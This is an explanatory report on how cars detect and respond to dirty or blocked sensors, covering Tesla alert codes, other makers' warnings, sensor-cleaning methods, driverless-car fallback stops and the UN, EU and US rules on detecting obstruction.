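Using the detector's own confidence as a warning worked worse than guessing, probably because frames with more objects contain both more misses and more confident detections. Several networks can also agree and be wrong. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road test at 25 mph in which all the networks at first missed the same stop sign.

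Zimmermann and colleagues instead compare a detector's internal signals with those of a large, general-purpose vision network. If the two diverge, their program rejects the picture as unsafe. With the program set to reject 5% of good pictures by mistake, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the pictures the program accepted, compared with 64.3% in all the test pictures. The tests used everyday photographs. A moving car that rejects a picture would still need another source of information.

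Kees and colleagues keep using the poor picture but make the detector more cautious by having it report pedestrians at lower confidence. Their program measures 12 properties of the picture, including brightness, contrast and sharpness, and calculates how typical it is of the pictures used in training. For a typical picture, the software reports a pedestrian only if its confidence is at least 0.7. This threshold falls smoothly towards zero as pictures become less typical.

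Lowering the threshold of one detector raised the average share of pedestrians found per picture from 42.8% to 47.4%, while the share of detections that were correct fell only from 99.6% to 98.4%. The detector still missed more than half of the pedestrians on average, so a lower threshold can't replace a clean lens. Kees and colleagues point out that with a completely corrupted picture, the software would constantly report pedestrians and the car would never set off.

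## Which fault codes appear, and which functions switch off?

When a car detects that a sensor's view is too poor, it usually warns the driver, stores a code and switches off the functions that rely on that sensor. Tesla explains many of its codes to owners, so its cars are a well-documented example.

Tesla calls these codes alerts. According to iFixit's *Model S Alert Codes*, a conventional fault code identifies a fault, while a Tesla alert records any event of interest, including normal behaviour and things like driving with a door open. Tessie, a service that collects data from Tesla cars for their owners, announced a searchable list of more than 17,000 Tesla codes in *What's new in 14.3* (2025).

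### Six alerts that Tesla explains

The six alerts below come from the *Troubleshooting Alerts* part of Tesla's owner's manual. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Tesla groups them with several other functions as "Self-Driving features", although a human has to supervise them at all times.

| Alert | Stated causes | What is disabled | How it clears | What Tesla tells the driver |
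|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP_w221, front radar | Snow, ice, dirt or mud on the bumper | Cruise control and Autosteer | When the radar's view is adequate again | OK to drive. Check the bumper before the next drive. Book service if the alert persists with nothing visible there. |
| APP_w222, front camera | Dirt, bad weather, glare, darkness, condensation, monotonous surroundings | Cruise control and Autosteer | When the front cameras' view is adequate again | OK to drive. Clean the windscreen, and use cabin heat and the defroster on condensation. |
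| APP_w304, any camera | The same as for APP_w222 | Some or all Self-Driving features | When the cameras regain visibility | OK to drive. Clean the cameras if the alert lasts until the destination. |
| APP_w396, haze | Hazy residue on the windscreen | Some or all Self-Driving features may be limited | Sometimes by itself, otherwise after cleaning | OK to drive. Check for dirt and wiper streaks. Book service if the alert returns on the next drive. |
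| APP_w009, emergency braking | Several, not listed | Automatic emergency braking | Usually at the start of the next drive | Usually no action. Book service if it persists or becomes more frequent. |
| APP_w048, Self-Driving features | Several, not listed | Depending on the car, cruise control, Autosteer, emergency braking, and collision and lane warnings | Typically on the next drive | Look for other alerts that give the cause. Book service if it persists. |

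The Model Y version of Tesla's *Troubleshooting Alerts* leaves out APP_w221. Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in 2021, so many Teslas have no radar that snow could block.

### One code for dirt, darkness and tunnel walls

APP_w222 and APP_w304 mean that a camera isn't providing a usable picture, but they don't identify the cause. Possible causes include mud on the lens, which can be cleaned off, as well as fog and unlit streets at night. Tesla also lists tunnel walls and motorway dividers, whose featureless surfaces can cause a sharpness test to classify a clean camera as covered.

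Tesla leaves it to the driver to find the cause by elimination. For APP_w304, the advice amounts to four steps:

1. Keep driving. Glare, fog and tunnel walls go away without any help.
2. If the alert is still there at the destination, clean the cameras before the next drive.
3. If cleaning doesn't help, look for condensation inside the camera housings in the door pillars, and dry it with warm air from the vents.
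4. If the alert lasts until the end of the next drive, book service.

This is a reasonable way to separate the causes, but it can take two drives, and the driver goes without some functions in the meantime.

In 2024 Tesla added a screen that can show which of the three cameras behind the windscreen is affected, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla significantly improves dirty camera alerts in 2024.33.5*. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed* reports that earlier software gave only a general "degraded" warning, sometimes several times in quick succession.

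The new message also told drivers to clean off dirt and debris, which is bad advice if the cause is the sun. In *Camera visibility limited*, a post on a Tesla Cybertruck owners' forum, CYBERUN reports getting this instruction on every drive at sunrise or sunset. That is one owner's experience, but it fits Tesla's own list of causes.

Tesla's software distinguishes a poor camera picture from a missing one. A camera that stops sending data or fails to start sets a different alert, which Tessie's *APP_w305_lssCamStreamExit* describes. The driver then sees that the cameras for Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance, are unavailable and that features may return on the next drive, but isn't asked to clean anything. The software can easily tell the two problems apart because the camera link's own checks detect a lost data stream.

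Another alert appears when the front camera stays blocked. According to Tessie's *APP_w334_frontCameraOccluded*, the alert's advice is to inspect the camera housing for obstructions. The car can give more definite advice here because a lasting blockage rules out a tunnel or low sun.

### What "OK to drive" leaves out

Tesla tells drivers that the car is OK to drive with any of the four visibility alerts in the table. The driver can still steer and brake as usual, but some safety functions may not be working.

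Tesla's explanations of the radar and front-camera alerts mention the loss of cruise control and Autosteer but not of emergency braking. Emergency braking may be lost too, because Tesla notes that the conditions behind other alerts can make it unavailable. A driver who sees only "Cruise control unavailable" therefore can't tell whether the car will brake for a pedestrian. APP_w009, if it appears, shows whether emergency braking is available, and APP_w048 may also show this, depending on the car.

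Losing a warning is much harder to notice than losing cruise control, when the car stops holding its speed. Tessie's *APP_w304_lssCamBlockedStatus* lists two functions that may be lost when a camera is blocked: Lane Departure Avoidance, which helps keep the car from drifting out of its lane, and Side Collision Warning. The car may then fail to warn of a vehicle in the blind spot during a lane change, and a driver who missed the blocked-camera alert could not tell from the lack of a warning whether the lane was empty.

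Tessie lists no message for some codes, including *PM_a030_inconsistentAebState*. This code relates to a safety monitor that switches off emergency braking for the rest of the drive if data from sensors or other computers looks implausible. The more general APP_w009 may appear alongside it, since that alert also covers the loss of emergency braking, but Tesla doesn't publish how the two are linked.

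The car also disables the windscreen camera's heater if it draws less than 1 amp, and keeps it off until the vehicle next goes to sleep, according to Tessie's *VCFRONT_a354_windshieldCameraHeaterUndercurrent*. Only service staff see the code, so on a frosty morning the driver might get a blocked-camera alert, clean the outside of the glass and never learn that the heater was off.

The threshold for switching off can also differ between functions. In a filing published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, Tesla said that in early 2025 it had made the front-camera check stricter for Summon, which moves the car with nobody in the driver's seat. The change was meant to reduce missed blockages from snow and condensation. A stricter check makes sense for Summon because the car moves slowly, so refusing to start causes little inconvenience, and there is no driver inside to notice a misted camera.

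### Haze on the inside of the windscreen

APP_w396 is the only one of the six alerts that names a single material. Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD Camera Alert with Surprise Free Service* (2025) explains that plastics in the cabin give off gases, which slowly form a film on the inside of the windscreen and in the camera housing. The film causes the most trouble in direct sun, heavy rain or bright headlights.

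In November 2025 Tesla began showing owners a message about this film and offering to remove it for free. The message arrived with version 14.1.7 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's most capable driver assistance system. TeslaMagz's *Tesla offers no-cost camera cleaning after new warning update* quotes the message, which describes a 15-minute appointment. The job normally cost 60 to 85 dollars. By mid-2026 service centres were charging for it again, at 50 to 89 dollars, TeslaMagz reports.

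The detector seems to be older than the message. The change log in Tesla's *Clean Forward Camera View (Precision Cleaning of Inboard Glass) (Restore) (RoW)* (2025), the cleaning procedure for cars outside North America, records an August 2025 update to the steps for a residue alert. In late 2025, the car probably began notifying its owner as well as the technician.

The cleaning is fiddly because the film lies behind the camera assembly. Tesla's *Clean Forward Camera View (Precision Cleaning of Inboard Glass)* (2026) sets out the current procedure:

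1. The technician cleans the wiper blades and the outside of the windscreen, then lets the glass dry for a minute. This rules out dirt that a driver could have removed.
2. Indoors, the technician shines an LED flashlight through the glass in front of the cameras and looks for haze. The job goes ahead only if haze is visible.
3. The mirror, its cover, the camera assembly and the glare shield come off.
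4. The technician wipes the glass with moist lens wipes and then with dry cleanroom wipes, and inspects it again with the flashlight.
5. The car's screen shows a live picture from each front camera. If a picture is still blurred, the technician cleans the lenses too.
6. After refitting the parts, the technician connects a laptop, runs a routine called "Windshield clean complete" and resets the driver assistance system.

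The last step suggests that the car stores the haze result instead of checking the glass anew on each drive. That would make sense for a film that builds up over months, since one drive on a cloudy day might show no sign of it. But Tesla doesn't explain how the car detects haze, so this is a guess.

Tesla's instructions also allow for false alarms. In the 2025 version for cars outside North America, a technician who finds nothing with the flashlight checks the live camera images. If those are also clear, the technician skips the cleaning and looks for another cause.

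In September 2026, an update to version 14.3.9 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software wrongly flagged clean cameras and told many owners to book service. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving bug falsely flags dirty cameras, demands service* that Tesla confirmed the error and began cancelling the appointments. Owners cannot easily check such an alert, because film on the glass is hard to see without a flashlight and the relevant part of the glass is behind trim.

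### How often the alerts appear

Tessie publishes what it calls a "live incidence rate" for each code:

| Alert | What sets it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| APP_w304 | One or more cameras blocked | 4.22% |
| APP_w305 | A camera's data stream lost, or a camera that fails to start | 0.11% |
| APP_w322 | An automatic wash, after the car detects a dirty windscreen | 0.11% |
| APP_w210 | The driver tries to switch on Autopilot with a front camera blocked | 0.06% |
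| APP_w221 | Radar blocked | Below 0.01% |
| APP_w334 | Front camera persistently blocked | Below 0.01% |

Tessie doesn't define the rate. It could be the share of cars with the alert active at a given moment, the share that had it at some point in a recent period, or this alert's share of all alerts sent by cars. In the first two cases, about one car in 24 had a camera alert, but in the third, the rate wouldn't show how many cars had one.

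Tessie's technical documents give only hints. The data feed described in *Access Tesla Fleet Telemetry* includes each alert's start and end times, which would be enough to calculate any of the three. *Get Firmware Alerts* includes a "recent_fleet_count" number, again without a definition. The name suggests a count over a recent period, which slightly favours the second or third reading.

APP_w304 is about 70 times as common as APP_w210, but depending on how the rate is counted, the gap could come entirely from how long each alert lasts. Tessie's *APP_w210_camObstrcted* shows that APP_w210 appears only when a driver tries to engage Autopilot, and that it clears after five seconds. If the rate counts alerts active at one moment, and a typical APP_w304 lasts ten minutes, APP_w304 would look 120 times as common even if both were set equally often. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that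 the front cameras are rarely the blocked ones.

How often other codes appear also depends on more than dirt. Tessie's *APP_w322_autoWiperWash* describes an automatic wash that can set its alert only while the car is waiting at a traffic light behind another vehicle, so the alert's rate is a poor measure of how many windscreens are dirty. Tessie's *APP_w221_accRadarBlind* lists the radar alert for every current model, including cars without a working radar, which would lower the alert's rate in any weather.

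The 4.22% figure includes darkness, glare and false alarms, and leaves out any obstruction that the car missed, so it doesn't measure how often cameras are dirty. It may also change with the season. These numbers are safest used as rough evidence that alerts about a camera's view are common, and much more common than alerts about a lost camera stream.

### Nissan, Toyota, Subaru and Polestar

Other carmakers also choose between one general message and several specific ones. Their owner's manuals differ most on whether emergency braking switches off along with cruise control. The details below vary by model and year.

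**Nissan.** In models such as the Rogue, a blocked front radar switches off emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. An orange warning light comes on with a message that the front radar is blocked. Nissan tells the driver to stop somewhere safe, switch off the engine, clean the sensor area and restart. Like Tesla's camera alerts, the message can also appear when the sensor is clean but the scene is empty. Nissan warns in its manuals that this can happen on long bridges, in deserts, in snowfields and beside long walls, where the radar receives few useful echoes. The system then comes back by itself once the surroundings change.

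Nissan's workshop codes are more specific about hardware. In many models, C1A16 means a dirty or blocked sensor and C1A12 means one with an off-centre beam. The code therefore helps a mechanic tell whether the sensor needs cleaning or realignment, although a desert road might also trigger C1A16 even when the sensor is clean.

Toyota's pre-collision system, which includes emergency braking, uses a camera behind the windscreen and a radar at the front. If either is dirty, misted, or too hot or cold, the system can become temporarily unavailable, and a warning light and message appear. Both go away when conditions return to normal. If they don't, Toyota advises having a dealer inspect the car. Adaptive cruise control uses the same two sensors, so snow on one of them can switch off both functions.

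Toyota's parking sensors have separate messages for dirt and malfunction. The first is an instruction to clean the sensor, and it can also appear when a sensor has frozen over. The second is a malfunction warning with an instruction to visit a dealer. This distinction is practical with ultrasonic sensors because mud and a broken wire change their vibration and voltage in different ways.

Subaru's driver assistance system, EyeSight, uses a pair of cameras behind the windscreen for both emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, so a blocked view stops both. In many models, a white indicator means that EyeSight has stopped temporarily, for reasons such as a dirty or misted windscreen, strong light from ahead or an extreme temperature. A yellow indicator means a malfunction, such as cameras that have moved out of position, and requires a visit to a dealer.

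Polestar compares its cameras' limits to those of the human eye, and lists heavy snow, rain and dense fog as conditions that impair them. It advises owners to replace the whole windscreen rather than repair cracks, scratches or stone chips in front of the camera. A workshop then has to recalibrate the camera.

| Maker | Does emergency braking stop with cruise control? | How the functions return after an obstruction |
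|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Not stated in the front-camera and radar alerts | By themselves, once the view is adequate |
| Nissan | Yes, when the front radar is blocked | After cleaning and a restart |
| Toyota | It can, because both use the same sensors | By themselves, once conditions are normal |
| Subaru | Yes, when the cameras' view is blocked | By themselves, once the view improves |

Subaru's arrangement is the easiest for a driver to understand, since one white light means all the camera-based functions are off. But a smear on the glass turns them all off at once. A car with separate sensors can keep some functions on, but then the driver needs to know which ones.

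### Functions that return and functions that stay off

A function can come back during the drive if the car can detect that the problem is over. This works for obstruction and reduced visibility because the sensor's own data improves when the sun moves out of the camera's view or slush slides off the bumper. The car can then switch cruise control back on after a short wait.

Emergency braking under APP_w009 stays off until the next drive. Tesla doesn't give the reason, but keeping it off makes sense after a sensor sends implausible data. Even if the readings go back to normal, the fault might return a minute later, and a car that brakes hard on false data can cause a crash. A new drive lets the computers restart and repeat their checks.

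If the fault occurs ten minutes into a four-hour motorway trip, the car could go without emergency braking for the remaining 3 hours and 50 minutes. Stopping briefly may help. When a driver exceeds Autosteer's speed limit and triggers a different lockout, APP_w218, Tesla tells them to stop completely, shift into Park and then shift back into Drive. Tesla doesn't promise that the same steps restore emergency braking.

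Drivers can't always tell from the on-screen message how long a function will stay off. "Autosteer temporarily unavailable" (APP_w207) can appear because of fog, faded lane markings or speeding. Autosteer may return within minutes if fog was the cause, but after speeding it stays off for the rest of the drive.

A third group of functions returns only after the car has recalibrated. If a Tesla's cameras lose their calibration, the car displays APP_w224 and keeps cruise control and Autosteer off until it has recalibrated them, which typically takes 20 to 25 miles (32 to 40 km) of driving. Driving on a straight road with clear lane markings speeds this up. If calibration hasn't finished after 100 miles (160 km), Tesla advises booking service.

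A code can also disappear while its cause remains, so an empty alert list is weak evidence that the cameras have a clear view. For example, APP_w210 clears five seconds after the driver tries to engage Autopilot, even if frost still covers the camera, and returns only when the driver tries again.

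## How do cars clear blocked sensors, and what does a driverless car do when it cannot?

A Tesla owner can wipe a dirty camera, but a driverless car may spend all day on the road with nobody to clean its sensors. Driverless cars therefore carry heaters, jets, blowers or wipers for their sensors. If a sensor stays blocked, the car has to slow down, change its plans or stop.

### The clearing loop

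Automatic cleaning works as a loop, although a given car may combine or reorder the steps:

1. A detector reports an obstruction, and the software waits long enough to rule out a passing splash.
2. The software chooses a remedy. Frost is likely on a cold, dry morning, for example, and mud is more likely in mild, wet weather.
3. The car cleans the sensor and disregards its data in the meantime.
4. Once the leftover water has gone, the software repeats the test that raised the alarm.
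5. If the sensor passes, the car restores its functions. If the view has improved but is still poor, the car cleans again. If cleaning made little difference, the car withdraws the functions that need the sensor.

A wash that changes nothing also suggests that the cause is fog, glare or a film on the inside of the glass.

When dirt blocks part of a camera's view, Uřičář and colleagues, who developed Valeo's first soiling network, suggest that the car disregard only the dirty part of the picture or trust the results less. Disregarding the dirty part suits older programs that examine each small area separately. A neural network combines information from the whole picture, so a patch of mud could also affect its results for the clean areas. In 2019, Uřičář and colleagues knew of no research on how this happens.

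False alarms waste washer fluid. Suppose a robotaxi has 20 washable sensors, drives 15 hours a day and uses 20 ml of fluid to wash each sensor. If its detectors wrongly report a blockage in 1% of the minutes when a sensor is clear, each sensor gets nine needless washes a day, and the car wastes 3.6 litres of fluid.

### Heat, water, air and wipers

| Remedy | Works best on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
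| Heater | Frost, thin ice, condensation | Slow, and leaves mud and salt in place |
| Warm-water jet | Ice, fresh mud, salt | Leaves drops behind and empties the tank |
| Air blower | Drops, loose snow, dry dust | Too weak for ice or dried mud |
| Wiper | Residue that a washer leaves | Wears out and can smear or scratch |

Systems often combine cleaning methods. Valeo's camera washer sprays warm water to clear ice, and some systems add a blower to remove the remaining drops, according to Uřičář and colleagues. Waymo (2021), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, said its fifth-generation cars have water-repellent films, bodywork that guides air around the sensors, a pulsed air blower and wipers.

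Heating a sensor window takes time. If a glass window 10 cm square and 3 mm thick is at −10 °C and covered in frost equivalent to 0.1 mm of solid ice, warming the glass to 0 °C takes about 630 joules, and warming and melting the frost takes about 330 more. A 20-watt heater would need at least 48 seconds to supply that heat. With 1 mm of ice it would need more than three minutes, and wind would carry away some of the heat. Heaters are therefore better at clearing frost before a drive, or preventing it, than at removing slush that lands on a sensor at speed.

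Some newer methods use electricity to remove drops. A piezoelectric element can shake them off the glass, and electrowetting uses a voltage to change their shape so that they run off.

### Dried dirt is much harder to remove

*Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation* (2023) measured how well one washer cleaned a lidar. The researchers sprayed 3.5 g of dirt onto the lidar's plastic window, then used a water jet at 0.5 bar for one second and an air jet at 2 bar for another second. The dirt included kaolin (a fine white clay), Portland cement and three standard test dusts, each mixed with water at concentrations of 10%, 30% and 50%. They also tested artificial bird droppings and fired crickets at the window with an air gun.

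The researchers washed some samples while wet and dried others with a heater for five minutes before washing them. A camera then measured how much of the window was clean. The paper defines "cleaning rate" as the share of dirt remaining, but the results make sense only if it means the share removed.

| Dirt | Result of the first wash |
|---|---|
| Three test dusts at 10%, wet or dried | More than 96.5% removed |
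| All five powders at 10% or 30%, wet | At least 94.5% removed |
| Kaolin at 50%, wet | Almost none removed |
| Artificial bird droppings | Cleaning rate 62 percentage points lower when dried than when wet |

A second wash helped greatly with some stubborn deposits, including cement and the Korean test dust at 30% and 50%. It also helped greatly with kaolin at 30%, but the paper doesn't list kaolin among the deposits that improved sharply at 50%. A car should therefore check whether the first wash helped before washing again.

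The results also suggest that cars should wash mud off promptly. A car that mistakes wet mud for frost and turns on a heater could bake the mud onto the window.

The researchers deliberately used a weak washer so that differences between the deposits would show. They measured how much of a flat part of the window the washer cleaned, not the lidar's range, and they didn't test ice, frost or road salt. The experiment is better evidence of which deposits are hard to remove than of how well a production car cleans its sensors.

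### How a jet can blind the sensor it cleans

Water from a cleaning jet obstructs the sensor as rain or spray would until it clears. A wash like the one in the experiment would disturb a sensor for about two seconds, and a lidar that scans ten times a second would lose about 20 scans in that time.

In a company text reprinted in Future Transport-News' *Training the Aurora Driver to Detect and Respond to Dangerous Road Conditions*, the driverless trucking company Aurora says nozzles on its trucks clean each lens completely "in milliseconds" with high-pressure air and washer fluid. The text gives no results by type of dirt, so it is unclear whether the nozzles clear dried mud that quickly.

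A car can reduce the risk by washing one sensor at a time while others cover the same area. It can also delay washing until it has finished a turn or lane change. The detector needs to pause during the wash and for a moment afterwards, or it may mistake leftover drops for a new blockage and start the washer again.

### When the sensor stays blocked

If slush freezes over a driverless car's sensor and two washes fail to remove it, what the car can still do depends on which sensor is blocked and what the others cover.

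**Slow down.** The car can lower its speed to suit the range its sensors have left.

A car with a blocked sensor can sometimes keep driving if it avoids certain manoeuvres. If the blocked sensor is on its left side, the car may still be able to follow its lane, but it shouldn't move left into traffic it can't detect. Lidar and radar don't show the colour of a traffic light, so a car whose cameras can't see the lights would need a route without traffic lights, or would have to stop.

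The car could then leave its planned route, let its passengers out somewhere safe and drive to a depot for cleaning. This makes sense only if the remaining sensors are good enough for the whole trip and the weather isn't about to block them too.

If a driverless car cannot clear a blocked sensor, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping, preferably in a car park or lay-by. If the sensor covers the side nearest the hard shoulder, the car may be unable to check whether it can pull over, and may have to stop in its lane. It is therefore better to pull over while one sensor is degraded than to wait for a second to fail.

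A driverless car that cannot clear a blocked sensor can ask remote staff for help. They can look through the working cameras, suggest a route or send someone to clean the sensor, but they may see no more through a blocked camera than the car does. The car also has to be able to stop without them, because the radio connection can fail.

Aurora's trucks follow a similar sequence. Future Transport-News reports that their software constantly assesses the range and quality of the sensor data. If conditions are too poor for normal driving, the truck slows down, and in severe cases it finds a safe place to pull over and wait. Aurora says that a truck with impaired perception also alerts the company's command center. The company also says that a camera lens covered in ice is unusable until it is cleaned. In heavy rain, the truck drives more slowly and leaves other drivers more room, according to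 Aurora's *Delivering a commercial service year-round*.

Aurora has tested part of this sequence on public roads. Engineers introduced artificial faults that the software interpreted as sensor damage, and the truck switched on its hazard lights, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports. The system is meant to bring the truck to a safe stopping place without relying on a remote human. Because the engineers supplied the faults, the demonstration tested the truck's response to a known problem, not whether it could detect ice building up on a lens.

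Torc, another company developing driverless trucks, similarly says that in severe snowstorms its trucks may need to pull over or change route, or people may have to take them off the road.

### What Waymo says about winter

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes heating elements and automatic cleaning meant to keep the sensors clear, so that a car can continue serving riders "without needing to pull over". The car also slows down and changes how it brakes when it detects a slippery road, and it sends information about conditions to other Waymo cars in the city.

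Waymo (2024) adds that it gave the sensors of its sixth-generation system extra range to allow for bad weather. This helps with thin films, but not with a patch of ice that blocks the light completely. For example, a lidar that reaches 250 m through a clean window would still reach about 175 m through a film that passes 70% of the light each way.

Lidar and radar provide backup when a camera's view is limited, according to Waymo (2026). The sixth-generation system has less than half as many cameras as its predecessor, so there are fewer lenses to clean. But each camera probably covers more of the scene, so losing one could matter more. Short-range lidars overlap with the cameras' views and would cover part of what a blocked camera misses.

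These are all company statements. Neither of Waymo's documents from 2025 and 2026 gives a success rate for the cleaning system or the amount of ice that would make a car stop. In October 2025, Waymo reported "tens of thousands of miles" of driving in snow. By then it had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. Even if all the snowy miles were fully autonomous, they would be less than 0.1% of the total.

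Waymo's service in Denver may soon provide better evidence. The company began driverless rides for the public there in September 2026, according to its announcement, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that Denver gets about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets less than five inches (13 cm). TNW adds that Waymo didn't say whether the cars would drive in snow, but has said they will come to a safe stop if conditions deteriorate.

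Clean sensors don't solve every winter problem. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reports that driverless cars struggle on partly snow-covered roads and that Waymo was still working out where to pick up passengers around snowbanks.

### Why operators have suspended service

Operators have suspended driverless services in bad weather, but the reports below don't blame snow, ice or dirt on the sensors.

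- **January 2026, Atlanta.** Forecasters expected up to an inch (2.5 cm) of ice. The day before the storm, Waymo had made no changes but was watching the forecast, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). May Mobility, whose cars carried a standby operator, said it would suspend service if necessary.
- **May 2026, six US cities.** Waymo suspended service after its cars drove onto flooded roads, as Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports.
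- **November 2026, San Francisco Bay Area.** Waymo paused rides before a forecast storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

Blocked sensors may still sometimes stop a driverless car. A single car that pulls over to clear its lidar may never make the news. And if an operator keeps its cars off the road during a storm, nobody finds out how well their sensors would have worked.

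In July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled software on 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Smoke reduces visibility rather than obstructing a sensor, but in either case a plan for stopping safely is of little use if the car doesn't recognise that it needs to stop.

### Ten seconds to take over

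At Level 3, the car can prompt a person in the driver's seat to take control. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022, lets the driver look away from the road on certain motorways. Besides cameras, radar and lidar, the car has a moisture sensor in a wheel arch and microphones that pick up sirens.

Several kinds of signal can end the automated drive:

- The car detects that it is leaving its permitted conditions, for example because of rain or roadworks.
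- A sensor or another part of the system no longer works well enough.
- An emergency vehicle approaches.
- A camera facing the driver indicates that they may be unable to take over.

The driver can also take control at any time. When the car requests a handover, the driver has ten seconds to respond, and the prompts become more urgent. If nobody responds, the car brakes to a stop, switches on its hazard lights, calls for help and unlocks its doors. This account comes from Mercedes-Benz and doesn't specify how much dirt on a sensor triggers a request.

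Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany was originally 60 km/h, and Mercedes-Benz later raised it to 95 km/h. In the ten seconds the driver has to take over, a car covers 167 m at 60 km/h and 264 m at 95 km/h. If slush suddenly covers the lidar, the car must be able to drive that distance safely with its other sensors, or start braking while it waits for the driver. Braking at 4 m/s² would stop it from 95 km/h in about 87 m, well before the ten seconds were up.

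A gradual loss of sensing is easier to handle than a sudden one. If snow builds up over half an hour, the car can ask the driver to take over while its sensors still have enough range for it to drive safely for another ten seconds. Because the wipers keep the windscreen clear, the driver may be able to continue normally even when the bumper radar or lidar is useless. In dense fog, however, the driver may see no better than the cameras, so a handover alone doesn't make it safe to continue at the same speed.

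## What do the rules require a car to detect?

Rules on driver assistance and automated driving generally require a car to detect a blocked sensor, or at least to warn the driver once it has detected one. None of the legal texts below specifies how much dirt counts as a blockage.

Most of these rules come from a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply a UN regulation, including EU members and Japan, accept each other's approvals under it. The United States writes its own standards.

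| Rule | What the car has to detect | How soon | What the driver learns | What the car withholds | How testers check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN 79, lane changes | A blind sensor | By the start of the lane change procedure | A warning | The lane change | They blind the rear sensors on a track |
| UN 152, emergency braking | Electrical failures (other failures need a warning once detected) | Without delay for electrical failures | Yellow warning light | Not specified | They disconnect a component |
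| UN 157, automated lane keeping | Failures, and conditions that shorten sensor range | Takeover request immediately after detecting a failure | Request to take over | Automated driving | Range tests, artificial faults, document review |
| UN 171, driver control assistance | Failures, including sensor blockage | No set time | Visual warning, and which features remain | The affected features | Artificial faults, document review |
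| EU 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | Faults that affect the ability to drive | No set time | Occupants or a remote operator learn of major failures | Automated driving, after a safe stop | Document review, track and road tests |
| US FMVSS 127, emergency braking | Malfunctions, including those caused only by obstruction | No set time | Warning light | Not specified | No set obstruction test |

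The UN regulations change often. The Council of the EU listed all four among those that the forum might amend in June 2026.

### Regulation 79: a blind sensor and a lane change

Paragraph 5.6.4.8.4 of Regulation 79 covers systems that change lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. In the version published by UNECE (2019), such a system has to be able to detect "blindness of the sensor", for example from dirt, ice or snow. The approval test has four steps:

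1. On a straight track, another vehicle approaches from behind and overtakes the car, which shows that the rear sensors work.
2. Testers blind the rear sensors by a method they have agreed with the carmaker. They can do this while the car is stationary, as long as nobody restarts it.
3. The driver speeds up and requests a lane change.
4. The car passes if it detects the blindness, warns the driver and doesn't change lanes.

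The carmaker also has to show that the detector works in other driving situations, but documents can be enough for this.

Another rule offers some protection against overnight frost. After each start, the car can't change lanes until it has detected a moving object further away than its declared rear range, which must be at least 55 m. This tests the sensor even if the car can't recognise frost. But one detection allows lane changes for the rest of the drive, so the check doesn't help if slush covers the sensor later.

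A test with fully blind sensors also leaves out partial obstructions. Under the regulation's formula for safe gaps, a car changing lanes at 95 km/h needs at least 46 m between it and a vehicle approaching from behind at 130 km/h. If a film of salt cut the rear sensor's range from 55 m to 40 m, the sensor would still work, but it could miss a vehicle that was already too close.

The forum adopted a new version of the regulation in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025). The new version allows approval of automated vehicles without manual controls. GlobalAutoRegs doesn't list paragraph 5.6.4.8.4 among the changes.

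### Emergency braking in Europe and the United States

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes automatic emergency braking compulsory in new cars, and UN Regulation 152 sets the technical requirements. The car must show a yellow light if a failure stops the braking system from meeting those requirements. It must also tell the driver if the system hasn't initialised after 15 seconds of driving above 10 km/h.

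Regulation 152 is stricter about electrical failures than about blocked sensors. The system has to check itself for electrical failures almost continuously and report them without delay. In the test, someone disconnects a component, and a warning light has to come on within ten seconds of the car exceeding 10 km/h. For other failures, such as a sensor blinded by mud, the light has to come on "upon detection", so it doesn't have to come on if the car never detects the mud.

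The US standard, FMVSS 127, requires a car to detect malfunctions of its automatic emergency braking, including degradation "caused solely by sensor obstructions" (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). The car must show a warning light if the system no longer meets the standard's performance requirements. This threshold is sensible because it depends on what the car can still do rather than on how much dirt covers the sensor.

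The standard may still allow a lot of dirt. Its track tests go up to 100 km/h, and a car at that speed needs about 62 m to stop if it starts braking after half a second and slows at 8 m/s². A radar that normally detects a car at 200 m would still detect it at 63 m after losing 99% of its echo power, so the braking system might pass without needing a warning. Pedestrians would be a harder test, because the same loss would cut an 80 m detection range to 25 m.

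NHTSA discussed obstruction testing when it issued the rule, but the standard doesn't include a test with a covered sensor. The standard applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for some smaller manufacturers. VBOX Automotive (2026), which sells test equipment, reported early in the year that the standard faced a court challenge but that the deadline hadn't changed.

### Regulation 171 treats mud and fog differently

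UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force in September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It requires an active system to detect failures that affect its safe operation, such as sensor blockage or misalignment. The car must then withdraw the affected features safely and show a visual warning. Other features can keep working, but the driver must be able to see which ones remain available. If the driver tries to switch on an unavailable feature, the car must report the failure.

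Fog and darkness usually count as "system boundaries", the limits within which the manufacturer designed the system to work. The regulation says the system "shall aim to" detect these, which allows for circumstances in which it can't, whereas "shall" alone would require it to always detect them. A manufacturer can declare a boundary that the system is unable to detect, if it convinces the approval authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe.

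The duty to detect mud is therefore stricter than the duty to detect fog. But camera software often can't tell mud from fog, so it may be unclear which duty applies when the picture is poor.

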